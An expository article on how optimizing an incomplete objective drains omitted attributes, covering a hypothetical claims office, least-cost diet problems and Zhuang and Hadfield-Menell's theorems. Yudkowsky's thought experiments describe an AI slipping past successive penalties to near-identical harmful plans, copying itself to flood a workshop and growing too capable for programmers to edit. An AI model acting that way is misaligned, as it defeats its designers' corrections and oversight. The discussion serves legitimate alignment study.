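# Protecting some omitted attributes while others stay exposed: how optimization pressure shifts to what is left out

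## An objective that mentions only part of what people value

Optimization under an incomplete objective occurs when a person, an organisation or a computer program works to raise a measure that covers only some of the things people value. As the measure rises, other valued things may decline because time, money or attention has been diverted from them. A common response is to make a rule protecting the neglected thing whose decline is most visible, after which the loss sometimes shifts to something the rule does not cover. Versions of this problem have occurred in planned economies, public services, pollution control and the training of AI systems.

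### A claims office

A hypothetical office that decides housing benefit claims has 100 staff hours a day. Staff normally spend 50 of those hours deciding claims, 20 checking one another's decisions, 15 talking claimants through the process and 15 on breaks. An hour of deciding closes four claims, so the office closes 200 a day. Head office then starts to judge the manager only on claims closed per day.

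People value at least four things about this office: that it gets through its claims, that it decides them correctly, that it treats claimants decently and that its staff get some rest. Each is an *attribute*, a measurable aspect of the world that people value. The optimizer is whoever or whatever chooses actions to raise the objective it is given. In this office it is the manager, and elsewhere it could be a factory director or a piece of software. The objective the optimizer receives is the *proxy objective*, which depends on only some of the attributes. Here it is claims closed per day, which depends only on throughput. Accuracy, courtesy and rest are *omitted attributes* because the proxy objective leaves them out.

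All four draw on the same 100 hours, the *shared resource*. If the manager moves the 20 checking hours to deciding claims, the office closes 80 more claims a day and accuracy loses 20 hours. That loss is the *drain*, the amount the optimizer takes from an omitted attribute to raise the proxy objective. Strictly, accuracy is the share of decisions that are right, and checking hours only contribute to it, but counting every attribute in hours keeps the arithmetic simple.

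The drain can continue only until each omitted attribute reaches its *lowest possible level*. Checking can fall to zero because staff can skip it altogether. Staff must ask claimants something to decide their claims, which takes, say, 3 hours a day across the office, and they must eat, which takes another 5. These levels hold whether or not anyone protects the attributes. A *floor* is a constraint that somebody imposes, such as a rule that checking must get at least 20 hours a day, and it holds only as long as someone enforces it.

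An office with slack can avoid these problems for a while. A better form might let the staff close five claims an hour, raising throughput without making anyone worse off. The problems start when such improvements run out, or when the manager finds it easier to reallocate hours than to look for improvements.

### Weights, floors and pressure

Head office could also protect accuracy by including it in the score. Suppose the manager now earns one point for each claim closed and 3 points for each hour of checking. An hour of deciding is worth 4 points, so moving an hour out of checking still gains a point, and checking falls to zero as before. If an hour of checking earns 5 points instead, the manager gains by moving hours into checking, and these come from conversation and breaks as well as from deciding claims. With constant rates, the office switches from no checking to as much checking as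 possible when the *weight*, the number of points per hour, passes 4. Real rates are not constant (the first hour of checking probably catches more errors than the twentieth), so a weight on errors caught could leave the office somewhere in between. Where it ends up depends on how well head office guessed the weight.

A floor doesn't require anyone to guess how many closed claims a correct decision is worth, but someone must choose its level, and it gives the manager no reason to provide a twenty-first hour of checking. A weight makes accuracy part of the proxy objective, so pursuing accuracy can also take hours from the attributes still left out. A floor leaves the objective alone and removes some of the ways of raising it. *Nearest unblocked strategy versus learning patches*, a post on AI design, separates the same two remedies. A designer who dislikes something a system does can have it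 maximise the old reward subject to constraints, or can change the reward so that the behaviour is no longer rewarded. The post treats the two as similar for its purposes, but the difference matters more where attributes compete for hours.

*Optimization pressure* is how far the optimizer goes in raising the proxy objective. A target of 220 claims a day takes 5 extra hours, which the manager might find without anyone noticing. A target of 280 takes 20. An instruction to close as many claims as possible takes all 42 hours above the lowest possible levels and raises output to 368 claims a day. Higher stakes or more time can increase the pressure. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) represents pressure as time in its model of a robot that keeps improving a partial objective. More options also increase it. For example, scheduling software that finds every idle five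 minutes lets a manager push further than a paper rota does.

### Why the left-out variables go to extremes

In *Of myths and moonshine* (2014), the Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell considered a system that optimizes a function of n variables, where the objective depends on only k of them. He wrote that such a system "will often set the remaining unconstrained variables to extreme values", and that if people care about one of those variables, the solution may be highly undesirable. He compared this to the stories of the genie in the lamp and King Midas, in which people get what they ask for instead of what they want.

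The sentence appeared on Edge.org in a comment on Jaron Lanier's *The Myth Of AI* (2014). Lanier, a computer scientist and musician, had argued that fear of intelligent machines distracts from the equipment that does the damage. In his view, a cheap assassination drone is as bad in the hands of teenagers as under the control of an algorithm. Russell argued that the danger comes from the ability to make high-quality decisions, where quality is measured against an objective that a human designer wrote, probably imperfectly. His argument doesn't assume that the machine is malicious or conscious. The Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) at Oxford quoted the comment on its site as a description of its position.

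In the claims office, n is four and k is one, and the extreme values are the 0, 3 and 5 hours left for checking, conversation and rest once the manager has pushed as far as possible. But Russell claimed only that this happens "often". *Dangerous optimisation includes variance minimisation*, a later post on the Alignment Forum, a discussion site for AI safety researchers, responds that his claim is not immediately obvious. According to the post, it is likely to hold when maximising pushes the variables in the objective to values that would not ordinarily occur, but might not when those variables need only reach some plausible value. This fits the office well enough, since a rota that closes 368 claims a day will look unusual, while one that closes 220 may look like any other office's.

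Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers on AI alignment, named the tendency towards extremes in *Edge instantiation*, a wiki entry he last edited in March 2016. He hypothesises that for most objectives people might write down, the top-scoring outcome lies at an edge of the space of possible outcomes and strikes people as a weird extreme. One of his examples is Bill Hibbard's proposal to train an AI on pictures of smiling people so that it would make humans happy. Yudkowsky answered that the best-scoring result would be a universe full of microscopic smiley faces, because more faces fit when each one is smaller. Ambiguity in the word "smile" would not cause this alone. A reading picked at random might be slightly off, but maximising picks the most extreme one.

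His other main example is the sorcerer's apprentice. Someone tells an artificial agent to fill a cauldron and scores it higher for more water, so it floods the workshop. The owner then forbids it to move more than 50 kilograms of material. The agent keeps its own movements under the limit but builds smaller agents, which build others and flood the workshop again. A modest target does not reliably help either. If the score is 1 for at least four buckets of water and 0 for anything less, the agent can still raise its chance of success from 99.9% to 99.99% by making copies of itself that keep refilling the cauldron. A human manager who needs to close 280 claims has a milder form of the same incentive, because aiming for 300 makes it safer to count on 280 even on a bad day.

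These are thought experiments, and Yudkowsky presents the problem as a hypothesis that he considers much less severe for less capable agents. They show that the limits people first think of (capping the agent's own movements, or giving it a target instead of something to maximize) still allow extreme plans.

### Forbidding one bad plan at a time

The failure of the 50-kilogram rule follows a pattern that Yudkowsky described separately in the Arbital article *Nearest unblocked strategy*. When a decision rule ranks X as the best option, the designer adds a penalty meant to exclude X and everything like it. The next-best option may then be X′, the one most similar to X that does not trigger the penalty.

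In his example, programmers give an AI the goal of human happiness. While it is weak, its best plans are telling jokes and helping landladies take out the garbage. With more computing power and more options, the best plan becomes giving people heroin. The programmers subtract 100 points for any event in which the AI administers heroin, and the best plan becomes giving them cocaine. They penalise every drug on the list of prohibited substances, and the best plan becomes researching a drug that is not on the list. Penalties on forcible drugging by the AI lead to plans for an outside machine that administers heroin, then for paying humans to do it, and then for an advertising campaign to promote voluntary use. After one more penalty, the AI goes back to helping with the garbage and all seems well. It later becomes too capable for the programmers to edit against its will, and it finds that it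 can alter human brains to produce extreme levels of their own opiates.

In this story, each penalty stops the plan it covers, but the next plan falls just outside its wording. The penalties could also have failed by being too small. They are weights, so a fixed 100-point penalty deters heroin only while heroin earns less than 100 points more than the alternatives.

Yudkowsky says the problem arises under three conditions. First, the system must be searching for whatever satisfies its criterion, so that when one route is blocked it looks for another. Second, the domain must be rich, meaning too complicated for anyone to be sure of having described every relevant neighbour of the forbidden plan. Tic-tac-toe is not rich, because a designer can check every square and confirm that no other works almost like the centre. Third, the designers must lack an exact definition of what they want. Chess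 is rich, but a chess program has an exact definition of winning, so nobody has to keep patching how it evaluates positions. He adds that people who obey the letter of the law do the same, moving to a near neighbour of whatever has just become illegal, but he gives no examples.

In the comments on the entry, a reader whom Yudkowsky addresses as Paul agreed with most of this but doubted its importance. He thought nobody sensible would build a system that maximises an explicit goal minus a list of exceptions, because the approach "looks totally doomed". Yudkowsky replied that advanced systems will probably maximise something over a rich space at some stage, however their designers describe them. Paul's objection was about future AI, and it has less force for managers, ministries and regulators, who already hand out partial objectives with lists of exceptions.

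### Where the hours come from after a floor

Arbital's account gives a reason to expect another plan after each prohibition. It gives less reason to expect the new plan to hurt something else people value, since the next-best option could in principle be harmless. The shared resource is a stronger reason to expect that harm. Suppose the claims office has a target of 280 claims a day. The manager takes the 20 extra hours from checking, because a missing check brings no immediate complaint. Head office finds the errors and requires at least 20 hours of checking. The target still requires 70 hours of deciding, so the manager has to find 20 hours elsewhere, and people value everything that is left to cut. The manager cuts conversation to its minimum and takes the rest from breaks.

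| Hours per day (illustration) | Deciding | Checking | Conversation | Rest | Claims closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary day | 50 | 20 | 15 | 15 | 200 |
| Target of 280 | 70 | 0 | 15 | 15 | 280 |
| Target of 280, floor under checking | 70 | 20 | 3 | 7 | 280 |
| As many claims as possible | 92 | 0 | 3 | 5 | 368 |
| As many as possible, floor under checking | 72 | 20 | 3 | 5 | 288 |

The rise in drain on the unprotected attributes, 12 hours from conversation and 8 from rest, is *displacement*. Here it equals the drain that the floor removed, so the leakage rate is one. Shorter breaks are "nearest" to skipped checks in the sense that they yield the same hours with the next-smallest loss to the manager, even though the two do not resemble each other. The last two rows of the table show that displacement does not always occur. A manager who is already closing as many claims as possible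 has drained conversation and rest to the limit before the floor is introduced, so the floor reduces closed claims by 80 a day and takes no more hours from conversation or rest.

The resource picture does not cover everything in the heroin story. Swapping heroin for cocaine evades a definition while doing the same harm. Similarly, office staff might write "checking" on their timesheets while they decide claims, and accuracy would fall despite the floor. Stricter enforcement helps with this evasion, but it does not stop displacement and may add to it, because the more of the 20 hours staff actually spend checking, the more hours the manager has to find elsewhere.

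Anyone about to impose a floor therefore needs to know which attribute will be cut next, which depends on what the optimizer can cut with the least loss to its objective. If tired staff decide claims more slowly, for instance, cutting breaks may not increase the number decided. Whether the office ends up better or worse off depends on how much people lose with each hour of conversation or rest that is cut and how much they gain with each hour of checking that is restored. Adding up hours cannot settle this, since the 20 hours returned to checking equal the 20 lost elsewhere. The number of floors also matters. If floors keep checking, conversation and rest at their ordinary levels, only 50 hours remain for deciding claims, enough for 200 claims at four an hour, and the target is 280. The manager can miss the target or cut a fifth attribute that nobody listed, such as the care with which staff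 read each claim before they close it.

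## Linear programs and why unmentioned variables go to their limits

An hour of deciding in the claims office closes four claims, whether it is the tenth hour of the day or the ninetieth. A problem is a *linear program* when its objective and all its constraints have constant rates like this one. *An Introduction to Linear Programming*, a 1964 IBM manual, describes linear programming as a mathematical technique for finding the best allocation of resources that have alternative uses, such as the allocation with the lowest cost or highest profit. The manager's cuts are so lopsided because the rates are constant.

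### Why some best plan lies at a corner

A plan is feasible if it satisfies every constraint, and the *feasible region* is the set of all such plans. With two variables, the region can be drawn on graph paper. *The Diet Problem Revisited* (Smith, 1961) draws one for a dieter who wants as few calories as possible from beef broth and pecans. A cup of broth has 4 grams of protein and 30 calories. Ten pecans have 3 grams of protein, a tenth of a milligram of vitamin B1 and 229 calories. The dieter needs 70 grams of protein and 1 milligram of vitamin B1 a day. Broth contains no B1, so the dieter must eat at least 100 pecans, which also supply 30 grams of protein. Ten cups of broth supply the other 40 grams, for a total of 2,590 calories.

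This plan is a corner of the feasible region, a point where two boundary lines meet. The other corner is a diet of about 233 pecans and no broth, with 5,343 calories. Along the edge between them, each extra cup of broth replaces about 13 pecans and saves about 275 calories. The saving never shrinks, so the dieter has no reason to stop halfway. (Smith also lists an iron requirement of 10 milligrams and calls it redundant, but on his own figures 100 pecans supply only 8. Enforcing it would move the best corner to 125 pecans and about 8 cups of broth.)

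The same reasoning works with any number of variables. If a best plan is not at a corner, it can be changed a little in some direction, and also in the opposite direction, without breaking a constraint. Neither direction can improve the objective, because the plan is already a best one, and neither can worsen it, because the objective is linear and the opposite direction would then improve it. So the objective is constant along the whole line. The planner can move along the line until reaching another constraint, which must happen in at least one direction because no variable can fall below zero. Repeating this leads to a corner that is as good as the original plan.

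This shows that if a best plan exists, at least one is at a corner, though other plans may be equally good. For example, if head office awards 4 points for an hour of checking, the same as for an hour of deciding, every split between the two scores the same.

### The counting rule

Fixing a corner in a problem with n variables takes n constraints that hold exactly, just as fixing a point on a sheet of paper takes two lines. Suppose there are m general constraints, and the only others are that no variable may be negative. At most m of the n constraints that hold exactly at a corner are general, so at least n − m variables are zero there. Some best plan is at a corner, so it has at most m variables above zero. For example, meeting nine nutritional requirements at the lowest cost from a list of 77 foods takes no more than nine of them.

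Each added constraint raises this maximum by one. The number of foods can rise by more than one if the old diet used fewer foods than its maximum allowed. For example, one cheap food might supply all the protein and all the iron. A cap on it could then bring in a second food for protein and a third for iron.

When variables have both upper and lower limits, the rule counts the variables strictly between their limits. The claims office has one general constraint, that the hours add up to 100, so a manager who closes as many claims as possible needs only one activity off its limit. That activity is deciding, and the other three fall to their lowest possible levels. The number of variables between their limits need never exceed the number of general constraints, however many variables there are, which makes Russell's remark about extreme values more exact for linear problems.

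### Stigler's cheapest diet

The economist George Stigler worked on such a problem before anyone had a general method for solving it. In *The Cost of Subsistence*, Stigler (1945) looked for the cheapest way to feed a 154-pound man for a year while meeting minimum requirements for calories, protein and seven vitamins and minerals. He knew of no "direct method of finding the minimum of a linear function", so he removed every food that provided less of every nutrient per dollar than some other food, then experimented with the rest. At August 1939 prices, the resulting diet cost $39.93 for the year and consisted of 370 pounds of wheat flour, 285 pounds of dried navy beans, 111 pounds of cabbage, 23 pounds of spinach and 57 cans of evaporated milk.

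In 1947 George Dantzig, a mathematician working on planning for the US Air Force, devised the *simplex method*, which solves linear programs by moving from corner to neighbouring corner. Jack Laderman of the National Bureau of Standards tested it on Stigler's data. Nine clerks with desk calculators took about 120 man-days to find the true minimum cost, $39.69, which was 24 cents below Stigler's figure. Like Stigler's diet, the best diet had five foods, but it included beef liver instead of evaporated milk.

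Bassi (1976), in a paper also called *The Diet Problem Revisited*, repeated the exercise with 117 foods at Illinois supermarket prices and 16 requirements. The cheapest diet had seven foods: white flour, whole-wheat flour, red beans, cabbage, spinach, dried skimmed milk and beef kidneys. It met seven requirements exactly and exceeded the other nine, supplying about three times the required vitamin B12. The counting rule predicts this match between the number of foods and the number of exactly met requirements at an ordinary corner. Under Stigler's nine requirements, at the 1975 allowances, the cheapest diet had six foods and cost $139.14 a year. The seven extra requirements added only one food and $20.44, because the foods already in the diet met most of them.

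Both diets leave out taste and variety, and neither economist claimed otherwise. Stigler wrote that nobody recommended such diets for anyone, as Garille and Gass (2001) noted in *Stigler's Diet Problem Revisited*. The foods people would miss are at zero because nothing in the problem rewards including them.

### Dantzig's menus

Dantzig later tried the method on himself. In the early 1950s, while he was working at the RAND Corporation, his doctor told him to lose weight. In *The Diet Problem*, Dantzig (1990) says he had data on more than 500 foods and set a limit of 1,500 calories a day. Since dieters are always hungry, he chose to maximise the feeling of fullness, which he measured as the weight of the food minus its water.

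Dantzig's wife Anne thought the first evening's menu weird but conceivable until he read out the last item, 500 gallons of vinegar. His data source listed vinegar as a weak acid with no water, so each gallon counted as solid food. He decided vinegar was not a food and removed it. The next menu included 200 bouillon cubes a day. Dantzig tried four in a cup of hot water and spat it out. When he asked his doctor why the nutritional requirements set no limit on salt, the doctor answered that most people had enough sense not to take too much. Dantzig capped the cubes at three a day. He says this is how upper bounds on variables in linear programming began.

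The next menu had two pounds of bran a day. Anne doubted he would make it to the hospital if he ate that much and allowed him a couple of cupfuls, so he put an upper limit on bran as well. The menu after that was almost the same, with two pounds of blackstrap molasses in place of the bran. Anne then planned the meals herself, using some ideas from the printouts, and he lost 22 pounds.

Dantzig told this story for laughs some forty years afterwards, so the exact quantities are somewhat doubtful, but it still shows several ways that maximising can go wrong. The vinegar came from a data error, and maximising favours whichever food's errors make it look best. The bouillon cubes came from an omitted attribute, since nothing in the model limited salt. The molasses came from the repair. It was apparently close to bran in nutritional content, so when Dantzig capped the bran, molasses became the best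 remaining source of dry weight. Some sixty years later, Yudkowsky described this pattern as the nearest unblocked strategy.

Capping every food from the start can still leave an extreme diet. Locks (1980), in *The "Stigler Gap"*, looked for the cheapest month's food for a man in Stillwater, Oklahoma, with 392 foods to choose from and at most 90 servings of each, one per meal. The diet had 20 foods and cost $15.55. It included white sugar, brown sugar and margarine at every meal, and chocolate snaps at 89 meals out of 90. Seven of the foods were within two servings of the cap. Locks then set a much lower cap for most foods, based on how many meals a dietitian would leave between servings, and added rules about meat, vegetables, fruit, desserts and other groups. The new diet had 68 foods and cost about $34.50, and nutritional consultants thought it relatively good. AMPL's *Diet and Other Input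 Models*, a modern textbook exercise, gives every food a lower and an upper limit.

### A manager with a quota

In a hypothetical example, a manager must free 60 units of a shared resource and can do so only by letting three attributes, A, B and C, decline. Each unit of decline in A frees 3 units of the resource, each unit in B frees 2 and each unit in C frees 1. Each unit of decline takes one unit of effort, and no attribute can decline by more than 30 units. If a, b and c are the declines, the manager minimises total effort, a + b + c, subject to 3a + 2b + c ≥ 60 and 0 ≤ a, b, c ≤ 30.

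Without any floors, the manager lets A fall by 20 and leaves B and C unchanged. If head office then forbids any decline in A, B falls by 30, its whole range. If head office protects both A and B, lowering C can free only 30 units, so the manager cannot meet the quota.

| Floors (illustration) | Fall in A | Fall in B | Fall in C | Effort | Harm from A and B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20 | 0 | 0 | 20 | 40 |
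| A may not fall | 0 | 30 | 0 | 30 | 120 |
| A may not fall, B by at most 20 | 0 | 20 | 20 | 40 | 80 |
| Neither A nor B may fall | 0 | 0 | 30 | quota not met | 0 |

Suppose that people lose 2 units of value for each unit of decline in A and 4 for each unit of decline in B. The floor under A then raises harm from 40 to 120. All 60 units of resource now come from B, so the leakage rate is one. B matters twice as much per unit and has to fall 1.5 times as far to free the same resource, so the harm triples. The *sensitivity* of an attribute, the value lost per unit of shared resource moved out of it, is two-thirds for A and 2 for B.

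The manager turns to B next because freeing one unit of resource takes a third of a unit of effort through A, half a unit through B and a whole unit through C. A plan that draws on C while B still has room wastes effort, since moving one unit of the burden from C to B would save half a unit. The manager therefore uses up the available source that takes the least effort before starting on the next, regardless of how much people lose. The same floor would have helped if people had cared little about B.

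### What the manager would pay

The *shadow price* of a constraint is how much the optimizer's result improves when the constraint loosens by one unit. Suppose head office has forbidden any decline in A and now allows a decline of one unit. Lowering A by that unit takes one unit of effort and frees 3 units of resource, so B can decline by 1.5 units less. The manager saves half a unit of effort overall, which is the shadow price of the floor on A. The shadow price stays the same until A has fallen by 20, then drops to zero.

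If head office also limits B's decline to 20 units, the last units of resource have to come from C. One unit of decline in A would now replace three in C and save 2 units of effort. The shadow price of A's floor has risen from 0.5 to 2, although the floor itself hasn't changed. The manager now has four times as much reason to lobby against it, or to relabel a decline in A as something else. Head office may see this as a sudden loss of discipline over A, when the cause was the new rule about B. The rule about B reduces the total harm only if people lose less than 2 units of value for each unit of decline in C, and even then the harm is at least 80, double what it was with no floors.

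Before head office protected A, a floor under B would have had a shadow price of zero. The manager would have complied without effort, because B was not worth cutting. Easy compliance at that stage is weak evidence about whether B will be at risk later.

Upper limits on foods also have shadow prices. In the NEOS Guide's *The Diet Problem*, the cheapest diet includes 10 servings each of milk and bread, the maximum allowed, and 1.94 servings of corn, which is between its limits. Raising the limit on bread by one serving would cut the cost by about 11 cents, and doing the same for milk would cut it by about 7 cents. Raising the limit on corn would save nothing. Smith describes similar prices for the nutrient requirements, measured as the number of calories that each vitamin or mineral adds to the diet. Such prices can also help test whether a list of minimum requirements is long enough.

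### When returns diminish

Linear problems have corner solutions because the tenth unit of decline takes no more effort than the first. Suppose instead that effort grows with the square of the decline in each attribute. With no floors, the manager then takes some from all three, and A falls by about 12.9 units, B by 8.6 and C by 4.3. This is an *interior solution*, meaning that no variable is at its limit. If head office protects A, B falls by 24 and C by 12. In both cases, the unprotected attributes decline until the next unit of resource takes the same effort from any of them. Protecting A still moves the drain, but to both B and C, and in other curved problems some of the drain may not move at all.

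The curved diet model in *The Cost of Decent Subsistence* works on the same principle. A person's liking for a food depends on how much of it they eat and how often, and the planner maximises total preference within a budget and dietary limits. If a person enjoys the fifth plate of beans in a week less than the first, the planner has a reason to stop serving beans before any rule requires it.

Diminishing returns do not always prevent corner solutions. If even the first unit from C takes a lot of effort, the manager will leave C alone. Increasing returns make extremes more likely. For instance, closing a whole office saves rent that thinning the staff in every office would not.

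Real problems look most linear when people buy or mix materials, because two tonnes of scrap contain twice the iron of one. *Blending Models* lists animal feed, crude oil, scrap metal and wine grapes among the typical applications, and *An Introduction to Linear Programming* uses refinery scheduling as its large worked example. According to Masters (2025), early least-cost diets were used mainly to plan rations for the military and other feeding programmes. Staff time can look linear over a short range, when each hour moved from one task to another produces about the same extra output, but over a longer range people tire and managers run out of tasks they can easily cut.

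Whether the drain concentrates depends on the shape of the optimizer's problem, which can differ from the shape of people's losses. The claims manager gains as much from the last hour cut from conversation as from the first. Claimants may lose little when a 15-minute explanation is cut to 12, but a great deal when the last few minutes go. Because the manager's gain per hour is constant, nothing in the score slows the cuts as they become more harmful.

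## When optimizing an incomplete objective ends in loss

A linear program sends variables to their limits because its rates never change. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell proved that when an objective omits an attribute entirely, diminishing returns often fail to prevent such extremes. Their paper, presented at the NeurIPS machine learning conference in 2020, uses a model in which the rates can vary to determine when optimizing an incomplete proxy is counterproductive.

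### The model

A state of the world is a list of n numbers, s = (s₁, …, sₙ), one for each attribute. U(s) is the value people place on the state, and it rises whenever one attribute rises and the others stay the same. C(s) is the state's cost in the shared resource, and it also rises with every attribute. It is measured so that a state is within the resource limit when C(s) is zero or less. In the claims office, C would be total staff hours minus 100. Each attribute i has a lowest possible level, bᵢ. A state is feasible if C(s) ≤ 0 and no attribute is below its lowest level.

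A person who wants to improve the world can do so only through a robot, which stands for any optimizer. The robot receives a proxy objective P that increases with each attribute P depends on. It moves the world along a continuous path of feasible states and, in the long run, raises P as high as any feasible state allows. It may take any such path, even one that wastes resources. The model assumes that nothing else changes the world and that there is no uncertainty.

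### Why every omitted attribute falls as far as it can

According to Theorem 1, if the robot's path settles at a final state, every omitted attribute is at its lowest possible level there. Suppose the claims manager stopped while staff still spent an hour a day on checking. Staff could close more claims by spending half of that hour on them instead, so this would not be a final state.

Let f be the final state. The robot has raised P as high as it can, so no feasible state has a higher P than f. Suppose some omitted attribute o is still above its lowest possible level, so that fₒ > bₒ. Lower o by an amount ε small enough to keep it above bₒ. Cost rises strictly with each attribute, so the new cost is below C(f) and therefore below zero. Because cost is continuous, we can then raise some attribute p that P depends on by a small amount δ and still keep the cost at or below zero. Call the resulting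 state g. P ignores o and rises with p, so P(g) > P(f). This contradicts the fact that no feasible state has a higher P than f, so fₒ = bₒ for every omitted attribute.

This argument doesn't require constant rates. The tenth hour cut from checking may free less useful time than the first, but the robot gains by cutting it as long as it frees some. The quota manager whose effort grew with the square of each decline did stop short of the limits, but only because each decline added to the effort the manager was minimising. A decline in an omitted attribute doesn't count against the objective, so it gives the optimizer no such reason to stop.

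The proof doesn't involve U, so the theorem alone doesn't show that the final state is bad. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell acknowledge this and call the result unsurprising. People who barely care about the omitted attributes may be happy to lose them.

### When the loss has no limit

Showing that the final state is bad requires assuming that, for any number u, the set of states achievable with the available resources and worth at least u to people is *compact*. This means the set includes its own boundary and does not run off to infinity in any direction. Loosely, if the world changes far enough in any direction, it becomes either undesirable or impossible with the available resources. For this condition, attributes have no minimum levels and can fall without end.

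When this condition holds, Theorem 2 shows that for any proxy objective and any level of value u, each omitted attribute has a threshold. If the attribute's lowest possible level is below that threshold, the robot eventually brings value down to u or less. Since u can be any number, the loss can be arbitrarily large, provided that at least one omitted attribute can fall far enough.

The proof reuses the small trade from Theorem 1. Among the feasible states worth at least u, one has the highest P, because a continuous function always reaches a maximum on a compact set. From that state the robot can lower the omitted attribute a little more, if it still has room to fall, and spend the freed resource on raising P. The new state has a higher P than any feasible state worth u or more, so it must be worth less than u. A robot that pushes P as far as it will go has to pass this point. (If P goes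 up and down on the way, value may recover for a time, but it drops below u again and again.)

The converse of the theorem also holds. Without compactness, there is some proxy and some route by which the robot can push the proxy as far as it will go while value keeps returning to at least u. *Against Proxy Optimization* (Neth, 2026), which re-examines when maximizing a proxy does harm, gives an example with two attributes where x + y ≤ 5, people value x + 2y, and the proxy is y. Each unit moved from x to y is a net gain of 1 for people, however much has already been moved, so the robot can keep lowering x without limit and people keep gaining. If the proxy is x instead, each unit moved from y to x is a net loss of 1. So when compactness fails, some incomplete objectives are safe, but a designer still has to pick one of them.

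### How sensitivity creates the problem

The exchange stays good in that example because people's gain per unit of resource never shrinks. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell write the sensitivity of attribute i as (∂U/∂sᵢ) ÷ (∂C/∂sᵢ), the value of a small increase divided by the amount of the shared resource it uses. In the example it is always 1 for x and 2 for y. More often, sensitivity falls as an attribute grows, either because people care less about one more unit of something they already have plenty of or because the next unit takes more of the resource to provide.

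Proposition 1 turns this into a sufficient condition for compactness. Each attribute's sensitivity must never rise as the attribute grows, and must shrink towards zero. Every unit of every attribute must cost at least some fixed positive amount. Value and cost must both be *additively separable*, meaning each is a sum of terms, one per attribute.

To see why this is enough, suppose the world changes steadily in one direction. If no attribute falls, resource use rises until it exceeds what is available, so some attributes must fall to free resources for those that rise. As the rising attributes grow, their sensitivity drops below that of the falling ones. From then on, each unit of resource moved loses more value than it gains, and the losses add up without limit.

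One NeurIPS reviewer of Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's paper called separability "an incredibly strong assumption". It excludes, for example, claimants who mind a curt conversation much more when the decision is also wrong. But the proposition gives only one way to get compactness, which can also hold in other settings.

### A recommendation system with four aims

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate the model with a system that ranks content for users. Value is the sum of four attributes its designers care about: advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. User attention and screen space are limited, so the squares of the four attributes can add up to at most 100. Revenue is easy to measure and well-being extremely hard, so the designers put revenue and engagement in the proxy objective. The system starts with a chronological or random ranking, which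 is good for diversity and well-being. As the system optimizes the proxy, value rises, levels off and then falls quickly. The same thing happened with every pair of attributes they tried as the proxy, and each time people ended up worse off than at the start.

To illustrate the stages, suppose revenue and engagement start at 3 each, diversity and well-being start at 6 each, and the proxy is the sum of revenue and engagement.

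| Stage (illustration) | Revenue and engagement, each | Diversity and well-being, each | Proxy | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 3 | 6 | 6 | 18 |
| Spare capacity used up | 3.74 | 6 | 7.48 | 19.48 |
| Best state for people | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| Further drain | 5.83 | 4 | 11.66 | 19.66 |
| Further drain | 6.78 | 2 | 13.56 | 17.56 |
| Proxy at its maximum | 7.07 | 0 | 14.14 | 14.14 |

Sensitivity here is one divided by twice the attribute's level. At the start it is 1/6 for revenue and 1/12 for diversity, so moving resource to revenue benefits people. When both levels reach 5, the sensitivities are equal and moving more resource to revenue no longer helps. When diversity has fallen to 2, a unit of resource is worth more than three times as much there as in revenue, but the system is still moving resource to revenue.

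In Imbue's podcast interview *Dylan Hadfield-Menell, UC Berkeley/MIT*, Hadfield-Menell describes two phases like these. A little optimization of a neglected system gathers unused resources, and even a poor objective is good enough for that. Once the spare resources are gone, the optimizer takes from the attributes its objective leaves out. He suggests a parallel with executive pay. Companies began tying chief executives' pay to share prices, largely in the 1980s, because executives were paying too little attention to them. He thinks some of the harm the stock market does to everyone else may come from pushing the same measure too far.

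The result for every pair is weaker evidence than six separate failures would be, because all four attributes enter value and cost in the same way. If the proxy is a plain sum, the system finishes with two attributes at 7.07 and two at zero, for a value of 14.14, whichever pair the designers choose. Whether that is a loss depends only on the starting point. From a poorer start of 1, 1, 5 and 5, which is worth 12, every pair would leave people better off.

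The example also fits Theorem 2 only loosely, although Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell present it as a case of the theorem. A sum of squares rises with an attribute only while the attribute is above zero. Pushing diversity below zero would use up resource instead of freeing it, so the system stops at zero, and the loss is limited no matter how low diversity could go.

### Two starting points in one world

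Neth uses a simpler world with two attributes, x and y, to show how much the starting point matters. The attributes might be happiness and beauty. A state is possible if 2^x + 2^y ≤ 20 and neither attribute is below zero, so each further unit of an attribute uses up twice as much of the limit as the last. Value is x + y, but the proxy is only x because beauty is hard to measure. The best state for people has both attributes at about 3.32, for a value of about 6.64. The robot instead reduces y to zero, where 2^y still takes up 1 of the 20. That leaves 19 for 2^x, so x and value are both about 4.25.

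If the world starts at (3, 3), value falls from 6 to 4.25. That start uses only 16 of the 20 units, so the robot can first raise x to about 3.58 without changing y, which lifts value to 6.58 before it declines. If the world starts at (2, 2), value rises from 4 to 6 at (4, 2), then falls to 4.25, so people still end up better off.

Compactness holds in both cases because it doesn't depend on the starting state. Theorem 2 guarantees a loss only if the lowest possible level of y is low enough, and how low it must be differs for each starting state.

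| Lowest possible level of y (illustration) | Final x | Final value | Change from (3, 3) | Change from (2, 2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4.00 | 6.00 | 0 | +2.00 |
| 0 | 4.25 | 4.25 | −1.75 | +0.25 |
| −1 | 4.29 | 3.29 | −2.71 | −0.71 |
| −5 | 4.32 | −0.68 | −6.68 | −4.68 |

Starting from (3, 3), the robot does net harm once y can fall below 2, and from (2, 2) once y can fall below about −0.26. However far y falls, x can never exceed 4.33, so further losses in y bring almost no gain in x. This is the unlimited harm of Theorem 2, and it occurs only if y can keep falling. Many real attributes have a lower limit. Checking in the claims office cannot go below zero hours, and the theorem doesn't establish whether an office with no checking is worse than the ordinary one.

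For this reason, Neth finds compactness too weak to explain why optimizing a proxy leaves people worse off. He also finds it too strong, because it rules out every utility function with a lower bound. If every state is worth at least some minimum, then the set of feasible states worth at least that minimum includes all feasible states. That set is not compact, because attributes can fall without limit while the state remains feasible.

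His illustration puts x + y through the sigmoid function, 1/(1 + e^−(x+y)), which maps all values to between 0 and 1 and keeps them in the same order. The robot behaves exactly as before. The start at (3, 3) now scores about 0.998 and the final state about 0.986, so people still end up with something they like less. Compactness no longer holds, even though people rank the states the same way.

Part of this is unavoidable, because a theorem about arbitrarily large losses has to exclude scales with a minimum, where losses are bounded. But someone deciding whether to use an optimizer in an office or a school usually wants to know only whether things will end up worse than they are now.

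### Minimal Balance and Actual Balance

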